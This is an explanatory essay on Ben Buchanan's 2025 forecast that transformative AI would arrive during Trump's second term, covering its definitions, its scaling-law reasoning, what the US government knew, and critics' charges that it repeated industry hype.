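# Ben Buchanan's March 2025 claim that the US government expected AGI within years, and the responses to it

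## What was the interview, and who took part in it?

On 4 March 2025, the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* released Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Joe Biden on artificial intelligence (AI) until that January. Buchanan said that extraordinarily capable AI systems would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. People at AI companies had been making similar forecasts for some time, but Buchanan had spent the previous four years in the White House. The interview became a reference point in disputes over whether officials had simply adopted the AI industry's account of its own prospects, and over why a government that expected such systems had done so little about them.

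The episode runs just over 66 minutes, according to its podcast directory entry, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), and was produced by New York Times Opinion. Klein is a columnist there and the author of *Why We're Polarized*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson*, Fridman introduces him as one of the most influential voices on the American left. Klein's description of the episode, in The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, lists three questions for Buchanan: what he saw coming, what kept him awake at night and what the Trump administration needed to do. The interview also covered jobs and state surveillance, the parts that most interested the writer Doug Belshaw in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*.

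The interview's title overstates what the interview could show. Buchanan had been out of office for six weeks and spoke for himself, and the Trump administration was now in power. Klein wrote that former White House officials had told him the same thing, but a few former officials are not "the government". Buchanan had been more guarded while in office. At a Washington think tank in December 2024, he spoke at length about general-purpose AI systems and their value to national security, "without getting into the AGI discussion" (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

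### The terms

Buchanan defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do. Klein's episode description instead refers to a system that can beat humans at almost any such task. In her introduction to CJR's interview with the technology critic Max Read, *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025), Camille Bromley gives the usual meaning as a system that matches or exceeds humans at any cognitive task. These differences affect how the forecast can be checked. A system that drafts contracts about as well as an ordinary lawyer would meet Buchanan's definition on that task but not Klein's, and "almost" leaves open how many tasks the system may be unable to do.

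Read thinks the term "AGI" can't be fixed. He told Bromley that no widely accepted definition of it has a measurable component, and that people wrongly imagine a threshold, a day when everyone agrees AGI has arrived. Klein's wording gives Read some support, since the episode description includes the hedge "or something like AGI".

One way to avoid this difficulty is to define the technology by its effects. Transformative AI means AI with very large effects on the economy, security or society, whether or not it matches humans at every task. A model that could do most of the world's programming might qualify even if it could do little else. Timothy B. Lee used this term in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025) for what Buchanan expected before the end of the decade.

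A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it two years later. At the December 2024 event, Buchanan contrasted frontier systems with the older kind of machine learning that the Defense Department had used for years, in which engineers train a system on labelled examples to do one job. Frontier systems are large and general-purpose, so the same model can write code, summarise a report or answer a chemistry question. Private companies build them. Asked in June 2024 who was ahead, Buchanan named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024).

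In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. One example is "during President Trump's term," which ends in January 2029.

### Buchanan's career

Buchanan came to AI from cybersecurity. He studied at Georgetown University and took a doctorate in war studies at King's College London. His first two books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020), are about states breaking into one another's computers. He said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that he began to look into AI in 2014 or 2015. He had come to see hacking as an interesting but limited game of cat and mouse, and thought AI raised larger questions. Around 2016 he was writing a paper called "Machine Learning for Policymakers" at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on security policy. He then became a professor at Georgetown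 and a fellow of its Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power would matter more than data. The argument set him apart in Washington, where officials liked to call data the new oil, a view that favoured China with its huge population of internet users. If he was right, the United States had an advantage, because American companies designed the best AI chips and a few allied countries supplied much of the rest of the production chain. His third book, *The New Fire: War, Peace, and Democracy in the Age of AI*, written with Andrew Imbrie, came out in 2022.

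By then he was in government, having joined the White House in 2021 as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. He was part of a small group there that pressed for limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the administration imposed in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was special adviser on AI from June 2023 until January 2025, as Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) records. He then became an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington.

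This history gives reasons both to trust his forecast and to doubt it. Buchanan had argued for the importance of computing power before most officials had heard of the idea, and later events have supported him. But he also had a long-standing stake in the view that AI was about to become very powerful, because the policies he was proudest of made most sense if it did. He told ChinaTalk, however, that the chip rules were worth having even for someone who did not believe in AGI, since the same chips are used for nuclear weapons work and code-breaking.

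### What a special adviser controls

A special adviser has less power than the title suggests. He is a member of the president's staff who runs no department and cannot issue regulations, and his influence depends on the people he works for and on his ability to get agencies to act. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* accurately describes the job as "coordinating" the administration's actions on AI.

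Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 shows Buchanan's formal rank. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set up a White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies' work. It made the deputy chief of staff for policy the chair and listed 28 other officials, from the secretary of state to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but not the special adviser on AI, the post Buchanan held. The agencies kept their existing legal authority, so the council took over none of their powers. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, convened the council in January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

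Buchanan had more influence than the chart suggests, because he worked in the office of the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients. He told the CSIS audience that the government moved much faster when that office cared about something. His example was electricity. In September 2024 Zients and other senior officials met with the heads of AI companies, chip makers, data-centre builders and power utilities to find out what was holding up construction, and the administration then pushed agencies to process permits more quickly. Buchanan also helped with recruitment, and told ChinaTalk that the government had probably hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024.

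While still in office, Buchanan spoke openly about how limited his authority was. "We have very little control over what companies put out," he said at CSIS. He could not compel companies to tell the public what data they had trained their models on, or require labels on AI-generated images. He told the Washington AI Network that the government also lacked the authority to make companies secure their systems better, and that what it should be able to compel was "ultimately a congressional question". The executive order did require companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the Commerce Department, but it set no limit on what they could build. He had no part in investigations of particular companies, and thought he should have none.

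He seems to have learned some of this on the job. He told ChinaTalk that he had once imagined that someone, perhaps the president, made a decision and everything followed from it. In one meeting, a colleague called him "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory, but they were there to deal with the practice.

Buchanan's access to information matters as much to the forecast as his authority. He spoke regularly with the companies' executives and staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute examine models before release. AI also came up often in the president's daily intelligence briefing. He had much better information than an outsider, but a good part of it came from the companies, which decided what to hold back. Asked in June 2024 whether they told him everything, he answered, "I'm sure no company is telling the government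 everything."

### Why Klein invited him

Klein writes in the episode description that Buchanan was among the people who had reached out to him over a couple of months to convey how urgent the matter was. The callers included people from AI companies, researchers who follow the companies' work and former White House officials. Lee, who once worked for Klein, describes Buchanan as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen. The interview was thus part of an open campaign of persuasion, and listeners were hearing an advocate, though that does not make the forecast wrong.

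Klein says he chose Buchanan over the other callers because Buchanan was not connected to an AI company and had been at the "nerve center" of AI policy for years. On air, in a passage that Belshaw quotes, Klein said Buchanan was "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to announce that the technology was coming. Independence from the labs was a sensible thing to look for, because executives who predict AGI are usually also raising money to build it, which gives listeners good reason to discount what they say.

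Buchanan was not on an AI company's payroll at the time, but he could still have depended on the companies for his facts. He was in steady contact with them during the years at the centre of policy that gave him his authority. His own link to Anthropic came after the broadcast.

### The spring of 2025

The interview came out six weeks into a new administration that was changing AI policy. Trump had revoked the Biden policy on AI in his first week, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, and Sacks, a technology investor, had become the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Buchanan had acknowledged at CSIS that the Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order, but he expected "far more continuity than not" in the underlying policy because both parties wanted to stay ahead of China.

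In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. It came close to the best American models on several tests and raised doubts about the size of the American lead. Days after taking office, Trump announced Stargate, a data-centre project to which OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms had committed $500 billion over four years. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* uses that sum to show how much more computing power the companies thought they needed. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that heavy regulation could strangle the industry. The previous June, Buchanan had been looking forward to that summit as a chance to build on earlier safety agreements. On 27 February, five days before the broadcast, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its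 largest model.

Klein's episode was one of several prominent pieces that spring with much the same message. The technology journalist Casey Newton had already warned that sceptics underrated AI at their own risk, and Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* urged people outside the industry to join the discussion. Bromley reads all these pieces as aimed especially at progressive journalists and policymakers.

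Kevin Roose (2025), a technology columnist, wrote the closest companion piece, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, for the same newspaper. He thought that one or more companies would probably claim to have built AGI in 2026 or 2027, and possibly before the end of 2025. His definition of AGI was nearly the same as Buchanan's, but he was predicting an announcement, which a company can make without having built AGI. Roose expected arguments over whether the announced system was "real" AGI, though he thought they mostly would not matter.

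## What exactly did Buchanan predict, and on what evidence?

### Three claims under one title

People who discussed the episode often treated three different claims as one. According to the episode's title, the government knows that AGI is coming. Klein himself claimed that AGI would arrive in the next two to three years, a figure that CJR traces to his sources. Buchanan made a looser forecast: he thought extraordinarily capable AI systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term.

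Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, a summary for business readers, is a good example of how one former adviser's opinion gets presented as the position of the US government. It reports that, according to Buchanan, the government is actively preparing for AGI, which he thinks may be only a few years away. It says Klein heard the same message from insiders at "government agencies", but Klein's description of the episode mentions former White House officials. It ends by stating as fact that the government knows AGI is coming.

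The deadlines differ. Klein's window, counted from the broadcast, closes in March 2028, ten months before Trump's term ends. Lee says Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, which is at least eleven months after the term ends. Even one extra year makes a large difference under the kind of reasoning Buchanan used.

The claims also differ in what they predict. Buchanan's definition of AGI is demanding, since "almost any cognitive task" includes most of what people do at a desk. "Extraordinarily capable" has no specific threshold, so it could describe a system that found security holes faster than any human team but could not be trusted to run a small company's accounts for a year. That system would not be AGI by Buchanan's definition.

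Buchanan refers to both AGI and transformative AI without clearly separating them. *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a critique the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted the day after the broadcast, quotes him on the economic, military and intelligence capabilities "downstream of getting to A.G.I. or transformative A.I." It seems fairest to read Buchanan as forecasting transformative AI, with AGI as the strongest form it might take. Critics who hold him to his definition of AGI are testing a stronger claim than the one he clearly made.

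Buchanan called such systems "quite likely" to arrive during Trump's term, so their absence in January 2029 would not prove him wrong, as it would someone who claimed to know they were coming. "Quite likely" presumably means more likely than not, but Buchanan gave no number. It could mean 60 per cent, in which case their absence would count only mildly against him, or 95 per cent, in which case it would count heavily.

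Marcus aimed most of his criticism at Klein. He saw almost no chance of AGI within two to three years, and he complained that both men, "more Klein than Buchanan", had assumed it was imminent and moved straight to policy. In the same piece, he described Buchanan as basically endorsing AGI as a real possibility in the near future. That is a weaker claim, because even a one-in-ten chance is a real possibility. Marcus could be right about Klein's dates and Buchanan's forecast could still come true, if the systems arrived in 2028 or if they fell short of AGI but were transformative anyway.

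### The dispute over "humility"

Late in the interview, Klein told Buchanan he was frustrated that discussions of AI policy began by announcing that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history would arrive in two or three years, then became vague when someone asked what to do about it. Buchanan answered, "I think there should be an intellectual humility here."

Marcus took Buchanan's remark as gentle resistance to Klein's certainty about timing, and praised him for it. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that he had misread the remark, which Klein thought was about uncertainty over what to do. Marcus updated his post to concede that Klein "may well be right", though he still wanted readers to take the point about humility more broadly.

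The rest of the exchange supports Klein. He had asked whether the debate was about anything if nobody could name a policy beyond the limits on chip sales to China. Marcus's quotation has an ellipsis after the word "here", where it omits a sentence saying that you need some understanding of what you are doing and why before you take a policy action. Buchanan then says that a person can, without contradiction, "draw the lines on the graph", conclude that the technology will arrive soon, and still have no 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He was being humble about the plan, but he thought one could already say that the technology was close.

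Marcus quotes another remark from near the end, where Buchanan declines to say he knows "with certainty what the answer is going to be in 2027". This remark too is about policy, since the sentence begins with the decisions the Trump administration would have to make.

The position is coherent, just as a weather forecaster can be fairly sure that a storm will land this week without knowing which roads the police should close. The passage isn't evidence that Buchanan privately doubted his dates. He expressed whatever doubt he had about them in the words "quite likely". Marcus may be right that people should be humble about timing as well, but Buchanan wasn't making that point in the passage.

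### From trend lines to a date

Buchanan's remark about lines on a graph also describes how he reached his forecast. He told ChinaTalk that the lines came from scaling laws, which researchers worked out between 2018 and 2020 and which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. He singled out a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, saying it "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power mattered. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, gave him further evidence that investing heavily in the technology would produce a more capable machine. He said this was enough to convince him and several others who were about to join the Biden administration.

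The quantity on the horizontal axis is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. On the vertical axis is the model's error at its training task, which is to predict the next piece of a text. The 2020 paper found that the error falls along a smooth curve of the form

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the error, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. The small exponent means slow progress. Ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11 per cent. The curve impressed people because it was so regular. A company could train several small models, draw the line through their results and estimate how a much larger model would perform before paying for it.

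Turning the curve into a date requires an estimate of how fast compute will grow. Companies buy more and better chips each year. Methods also improve, so a given level of ability needs less training compute than it did the year before. This trend is called algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which measures their combined progress.

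Klein raised the argument, popular on parts of the left, that DeepSeek had shown that giant companies and huge data centres were unnecessary. Buchanan replied that companies would keep looking for efficiencies and that cheaper versions of older abilities would spread, but he expected the frontier to keep requiring a great deal of computing power and energy. On this view, a cheap and capable Chinese model is further evidence that AI is still progressing.

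The following arithmetic is an illustration with round numbers, not Buchanan's own calculation. The research institute Epoch AI, in "Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5" (September 2025), estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year.

| Years elapsed | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
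|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 5 | × 3 | × 15 |
| 2 | × 25 | × 9 | × 225 |
| 3 | × 125 | × 27 | × 3,375 |
| 4 | × 625 | × 81 | × 50,625 |

On these assumptions, effective compute would grow about 50,000-fold in the roughly four years between the broadcast and the end of Trump's term, but only 225-fold in the two years to Klein's earliest date. The systems of early 2029 would therefore have 225 times the effective compute of those of early 2027, so someone who thought Klein's dates absurdly early could find Buchanan's reasonable without changing any other belief.

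The result depends heavily on the growth rates, because compounding over four years magnifies small errors in them. If training compute tripled and algorithmic efficiency doubled each year, the combined increase over four years would be 81 × 16, or about 1,300 times, which is a fortieth of the first answer. The rate of algorithmic efficiency growth is especially hard to estimate because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same score.

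A 625-fold increase in training compute also needs chips, money and electricity on a scale that no company had reached in 2025. Buchanan, who has worried about the electricity himself, told ChinaTalk that China was far ahead of the United States in energy production and that he had expected the Trump administration to do much better on power than it had.

Another complication, noted in Epoch's title, is that GPT-5, which OpenAI released five months after the interview, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. That broke the simple pattern in which each new flagship model uses more compute than the last. But GPT-5 was the better model, so OpenAI must have got more out of each operation, for instance by putting more effort into the later stages of training, where a model practises solving problems. This helps Buchanan's argument, because it means effective compute can keep growing when training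 compute does not. But it also makes his forecast harder to check, because the number of chips was the part outsiders could check most easily, and that number alone doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

The contested step is the move from effective compute to general ability. Under the 2020 formula, the 50,000-fold increase reduces the error to about 58 per cent of its starting value, but the formula doesn't show what a model with that error can do. Such a model might be able to run a research project, or it might write much better prose and still lose track of a long task. Predicting AGI from the curve also requires assuming that lower error brings new abilities, and that these abilities eventually cover almost everything people do with their minds.

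Earlier increases in compute give that extra premise some support, because they brought abilities that nobody had specifically trained into the models. This is why GPT-3 made such an impression on Buchanan. Marcus rejects the premise because he thinks that large language models lack several things general intelligence needs and that more compute will not supply them. Even if the premise is right, the scaling laws don't show how far along the curve AGI lies. Forecasters have to judge that for themselves, so two people who agree on every line in the table above can still differ by ten years on when AGI will arrive.

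By 2025 there were good grounds for predicting that AI would be much more capable in four years. Buchanan could point to five years in which, as he put it, the scaling laws had held. His prediction that the result would be close to AGI was much less well supported, because it relied on his judgement, informed by what he had seen and by the people he talked to.

Buchanan's early bet on computing power strengthens the solid part of his case. But that bet did not forecast when AI will match people at most cognitive tasks, so being right about computing power doesn't show that he knew how far away such AI was.

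By late 2025 Buchanan was, if anything, more confident. He saw no sign of progress slowing and thought it might be speeding up. He mainly cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better algorithms. He said it had found a way to do matrix multiplication, one of the basic operations in training AI, 23 per cent better than before. He called this the best evidence yet of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If that process took hold, algorithmic efficiency would improve faster and the table would understate future progress. But a single gain of 23 per cent is modest next to the threefold yearly improvement already assumed in the table, so AlphaEvolve matters more as a sign that AI systems can contribute to this work than for the size of its contribution.

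### What the government had to go on

Buchanan had a forecast, but the title would be right only if the government as a whole also had one and had some way to check it.

His public remarks in office give little sign of this. In June 2024 he spent about half an hour on the Washington AI Network's podcast discussing elections, health care, watermarks, hiring and chips. He did not mention AGI or give a date for anything like it. The closest he came was saying that the most exciting thing about AI was also the scariest, "which is the pace of change". He said that the companies had made progress on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, but still had a substantial way to go. When the host brought up people who say that AI will end the world, Buchanan talked about Elon Musk's visit to the White House and the need to make companies develop AI safely.

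This silence is only weak evidence of what he believed at the time. The host never asked him when AGI would arrive, and a serving official who volunteered a date on a podcast would have made news that his superiors had not approved. He also explained his restraint, saying that the administration was not trying to sway public discussion about AI and wanted to make the technology "live up to the lofty claims" that people sometimes made for it. Nine months later, out of office, he made a fairly bold prediction about AGI himself. Either his view had hardened or he now felt free to express it, and the second seems likelier, given how long he had trusted the scaling laws.

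Buchanan told Klein in the interview that the administration had been preparing for a technology that it expected to arrive only after it left office, and that its successors would have to handle. If he remembered correctly, at least some people in the White House were assuming that very powerful systems would arrive after January 2025.

In October 2024, Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI, which was addressed to the whole national security establishment. Buchanan, who worked on it, recalled to ChinaTalk that a line in its introduction described the change under way as a paradigm shift within AI, as well as a shift towards AI. The line distinguishes general-purpose models from the older systems that agencies already had. It describes a change that had already happened and sets no date for AGI.

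Buchanan said the line was needed because many people at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would insist that they had been doing AI for decades, and would point to research they had funded in the 1980s. They had not yet accepted that general-purpose models were something new. Officials who thought that were poorly placed to know that AGI was about three years away.

*Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), an interview published by the research organisation RAND two months after Klein's episode, gives a similar impression. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice-president, came there from the Pentagon, where he had helped set up the Chief Digital and AI Office. Asked for the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he said, "To be honest, I don't know." He thought it plausible that AGI was near, but attributed this view to technologists at the forefront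 of the field. He added that a lot of people in national security "aren't up to speed" on where the technology might be going.

Mitre had left the government, so he can't settle what the government believed. But if the Pentagon had generally used an official estimate of when AGI would arrive, one would expect someone with his last job to rely on it, and he relied on the technologists instead. In the paper he was discussing, he and his co-author also declined to guess whether AGI would take a few years, a few decades or forever. They thought the government should prepare because the consequences would be so large, however uncertain the date. That is a reasonable position, and it doesn't require knowing that AGI is coming.

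Marcus, oddly, makes the best case for the title. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, had written on X as though leaders were not considering that AGI might be near. Marcus thought this absurd. He pointed to Buchanan, to Musk, who was then advising Trump, and to David Sacks, though he was only guessing that Sacks agreed. He added that the American and British governments had set up research centres largely on the premise that AGI was imminent. He was right that people in power were considering the idea.

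His point about the research centres is weaker. In June 2024, Buchanan said the job of the American centre, the AI Safety Institute, was to develop the science of making AI safe and to issue guidance on testing, for example on whether a model would help someone develop a biological weapon. A government could want that without expecting AGI, since a model that is good at only one thing can be dangerous in that way.

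Officials got much of their evidence from the companies, which raises the question of what they could find out for themselves. Company researchers wrote the 2020 paper on scaling, and the safety results that the executive order required came from the companies themselves.

The government did have some independent sources. The AI Safety Institute was due to begin testing models itself in the summer of 2024, which would have given it about six months of results before Biden left office. Such tests can show whether a model has become better at chemistry or hacking, and officials could judge the pace of progress by comparing successive models. But tests only measure existing models. To predict what models would do in 2028, officials had to extrapolate from past progress, as Buchanan did, and they had no better method for this than anyone else.

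DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provided a better comparison. In 2016 it ran a contest in Las Vegas to see whether machines could attack and defend computer systems on their own. Buchanan's verdict was "Eh, kind of", because the machines could compete against one another but the best humans were far ahead. In 2023 he pushed for a new contest using modern machine learning, which DARPA ran over 2024 and 2025. He thought the government learned a lot from the results about whether AI could find and repair software flaws. This evidence did not depend on a company's claims, and it came from a field he knew well. But it covered only one skill, and the contest was still running when he left.

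Officials were supposed to know where AI was heading, but they had surprisingly little experience of using the models. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that for basically his whole time in the White House, AI tools were not accessible on government computers, even on unclassified networks. In the interview, a surprised Klein asked whether nobody had got Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a brief of policy options. Buchanan said that they "definitely" had not, because the government had yet to sort out its own use of AI. Marcus regards such models as a security risk and thinks officials were right to keep them away from confidential memos.

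Buchanan called the intelligence agencies' understanding of the field still "nascent", though it had improved during his four years. He named a few senior people who grasped the subject, among them David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence. He thought the agencies needed a change as large as the one early in the Cold War, when they had to learn to spy from space and to work out what the Soviet Union was doing there. The agencies may hold classified assessments with more about AGI, but by his account few people there could write them.

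These accounts support a much narrower claim than the one in the title. A small group in the White House, including Buchanan, expected very powerful AI soon and had serious reasons for it. Many officials elsewhere in the government had barely caught up with the models already on sale.

### The consequences he warned of

In the interview Buchanan talked mostly about what powerful AI would do to national security, especially with regard to China. He said it was fundamental for the United States to keep leading in AI because of the economic, military and intelligence advantages. He borrowed an argument from John F. Kennedy, who had said that space science "has no conscience of its own" and that American pre-eminence would help decide whether it became a force for good. Marcus agreed that America had a role it could not give up, but he noted that the interview gave little detail about what the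 leader would gain. He asked whether a six-month lead would become a permanent advantage or only add a little to the country's output before rivals copied the technology. He suspected the gain would be small and temporary, because rivals had lately been copying new models very quickly.

Buchanan was most specific about cyber operations. An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then move through the network without being caught, and AI might speed up both. A machine could also go through all the data a state has stolen, which may be far more than its analysts could ever read. He later told ChinaTalk that Google's Big Sleep system had begun to find serious flaws in software, and cited a report in which Anthropic accused China of carrying out key parts of a hacking operation autonomously. (He said that he now does some advising for Anthropic and had nothing to do with the report.) He expects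 a difficult period at first, but thinks defenders may gain the advantage in the long run because programmers could run the same tools on their code before releasing it.

AI companies are an obvious target for theft. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to build it. Marcus singled out Buchanan's remarks about loose security at San Francisco house parties, where people who work on AI presumably say more than they should. If a rival can steal the leading model, the lead Buchanan wanted to protect is worth much less, no matter how many chips the United States keeps out of China.

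Buchanan discussed surveillance in China and the United States separately. He quoted a saying, found in both Chinese and Russian, that heaven is high and the emperor is far away. Even under an autocrat, the size of the country used to leave people some freedom from the state. AI surveillance might remove that freedom, and Buchanan told Klein, in a passage quoted by Belshaw, "I just find that terrifying." He was more torn about American policing. AI might treat similar cases the same way, which human officers and judges often fail to do. But he worried about bias, and about losing something humane in the justice system, since societies have sometimes revised bad laws because people broke them. The administration had asked the Justice Department to draw up principles for using AI in criminal justice.

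None of these dangers requires AGI. A system that is only good at finding flaws in software could upset the balance in cyber operations, and one that is only good at recognising faces and sorting messages could serve a police state. Most of Buchanan's warnings therefore still matter even if his timeline was badly wrong. GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* shows that he stands by them, though in grander terms. *The Bitter Struggle*, a later book he co-wrote, is about "superintelligence", which usually means AI well beyond human ability. In it, he argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first.

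Jobs are the exception, because the breadth of the technology matters most there. People who lose one kind of office work to AI can look for another, but they have far fewer places to go if AI can do almost any cognitive task. This was Klein's greatest worry, and he pressed Buchanan on it harder than on anything else. He told Buchanan that if AI was even half as big as Buchanan seemed to think, it would disrupt labour markets more than anything before it. Klein was sure that people in the White House must have discussed this. According to Marketing AI Institute, Buchanan had few concrete answers.

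## Was he repeating the AI companies' hype?

Critics who accused Buchanan of repeating hype meant different things. Some thought the companies had misled him. Others thought the term AGI was meaningless, or objected mainly to how people used the forecast, whether or not it came true. Only some of these complaints are reasons to doubt that very powerful AI would arrive by January 2029. The others are reasons to give Buchanan's word less weight, or to dislike the conversation he and Klein were having.

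### Incentives

Marcus made the bluntest charge, writing that the AI industry has a vested interest in making people believe AGI is imminent, because the companies could not otherwise justify their valuations. He said it has fooled many people in government who are not technical experts. He also complained that Klein gave little reason for his own belief except that people in industry and government kept telling him so. If the officials got the idea from the industry, their agreement with it was not independent evidence.

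Dave Karpf, in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, draws on a related point by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. As he reports it, insiders know things that outsiders don't, but they tend to be believers, and their careers and finances push them towards optimism. Even if nobody is thinking about money, people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, so agreement among those companies' staff partly reflects who applied.

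The political scientist Henry Farrell, who teaches at the same Johns Hopkins school as Buchanan, explains how such beliefs reach officials in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). He thinks the companies can shape debate because they have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced AI can and cannot do. He also says off-the-record conversations made it clear to him that prominent people in the Biden administration thought something like the "Singularity" was close. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised this term for the point at which AI can keep improving itself. Readers cannot check these conversations, but Farrell's account fits the picture of a small group in the White House who took the idea very seriously.

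Farrell doesn't think most of these people are hypocrites. He says a founder may find it hard to give up a belief that the next funding round depends on, but ordinary engineers and writers face less temptation. He also traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence to Vinge in the 1990s and to the writers Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s, well before companies were selling chatbots. This history counts against the charge that AGI is merely a sales pitch. But it also means that many believers didn't get the idea from studying current models, and people who have expected something for twenty years may be quick to see signs of it.

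A rough calculation shows how much dependence on the companies should matter. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and then hears an official say it will. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Who says AGI is near | Chance of saying so if it is | Chance of saying so if it isn't | The listener's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official with independent information | 80% | 20% | 63% |
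| An official who relies on the companies | 80% | 60% | 36% |

An official who relies on the AI companies for his view is much less informative than one who reached it independently, because the companies would have told him the same thing whether or not AGI was close. A second official who had heard the same briefings would add almost nothing. This is a problem for Klein, who said on air, in words CJR quotes, that "person after person" had come to him with the same message. If those people all trusted the same few companies, their agreement is not much more evidence than one person's opinion.

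But the listener's estimate doesn't fall below 30 per cent. Showing that a witness is unreliable removes a reason to believe him, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. To argue that AGI is unlikely, Marcus needs separate evidence, and he offers some in his list of abilities that he thinks current models lack.

He also points to the industry's record. Driverless cars are still unavailable in most of the United States after a decade of promises, and he quotes the writer Ben Riley on the "delusional, overconfident predictions" made about AI since the field began. Max Read asks why the promises about AI deserve more trust than the promises about cryptocurrency did. If most past predictions of this kind failed, a new one should start with low odds, perhaps well below 30 per cent. How low depends on which predictions count as similar, and a forecast based on measured trends may deserve better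 odds than a carmaker's promise.

Buchanan's best defence is that he wasn't relying only on what people told him. The scaling research that had convinced him came from inside the industry, but other people can test its claims by training their own models. Outside groups such as Epoch AI estimate how much computing power companies use, and anyone with an account can try a released model. Marcus uses this kind of evidence himself, citing a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini often gave wrong answers when multiplying numbers of up to about 20 digits.

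Public checks have limits, as Marcus says in a footnote to that example. The companies don't share their training data or full system designs, so an outsider who sees a correct answer often can't tell whether the model worked it out or had been trained on something very similar. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath measure a narrow ability to answer closed questions, and are poor stand-ins for companies' promises about curing cancer or solving climate change. Outsiders can therefore check that models are improving at tests more easily than they can check what the improvement means. Insiders have their biggest advantage with unreleased models, which outsiders can't check at all.

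Marcus does cite insiders when they seem to be speaking against their own interests. Remarks he cites from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the investor Marc Andreessen seem to suggest that just making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. Such remarks deserve extra weight because both men had a financial stake in AI, but it would be odd to treat company insiders as well informed only when they are pessimistic.

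Sceptics have stakes in the question too. Marcus has long promoted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and he thinks the rush to build larger language models has left it neglected. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them presumably work on the alternatives. These interests don't discredit the sceptics, but few experts would remain if everyone with something to gain were excluded.

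The charge that the companies "fooled" Buchanan also fits poorly with his career. He had written about machine learning for years before he entered the White House, though he was not a computer scientist. He told ChinaTalk that lobbying by companies with vested interests was undeniably a key part of how the government makes decisions, and that his group had pushed back on a fair amount of it. Nvidia, the chip company that has profited most from the AI boom, opposed the limits on sales to China and lost. That shows he could resist a company's demands, but not whether he could resist its view of the future, because he already held that view and Nvidia had no reason to press it on him.

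### Meaning

Read objects to the term "AGI" because it has no widely accepted, measurable definition. He thinks announcing AGI's arrival therefore tells readers nothing, and that respected journalists who repeat the announcement help the companies raise money. "You become part of the industry when you do that," he told CJR, referring to people who say AGI is coming.

His best example is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which, as he described it in April 2025, let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want people to accept AGI as a real thing that a board could recognise. According to the AI Now Institute, the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. This test at least makes AGI measurable, but a company could pass it by selling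 a fairly limited product to a very large number of people.

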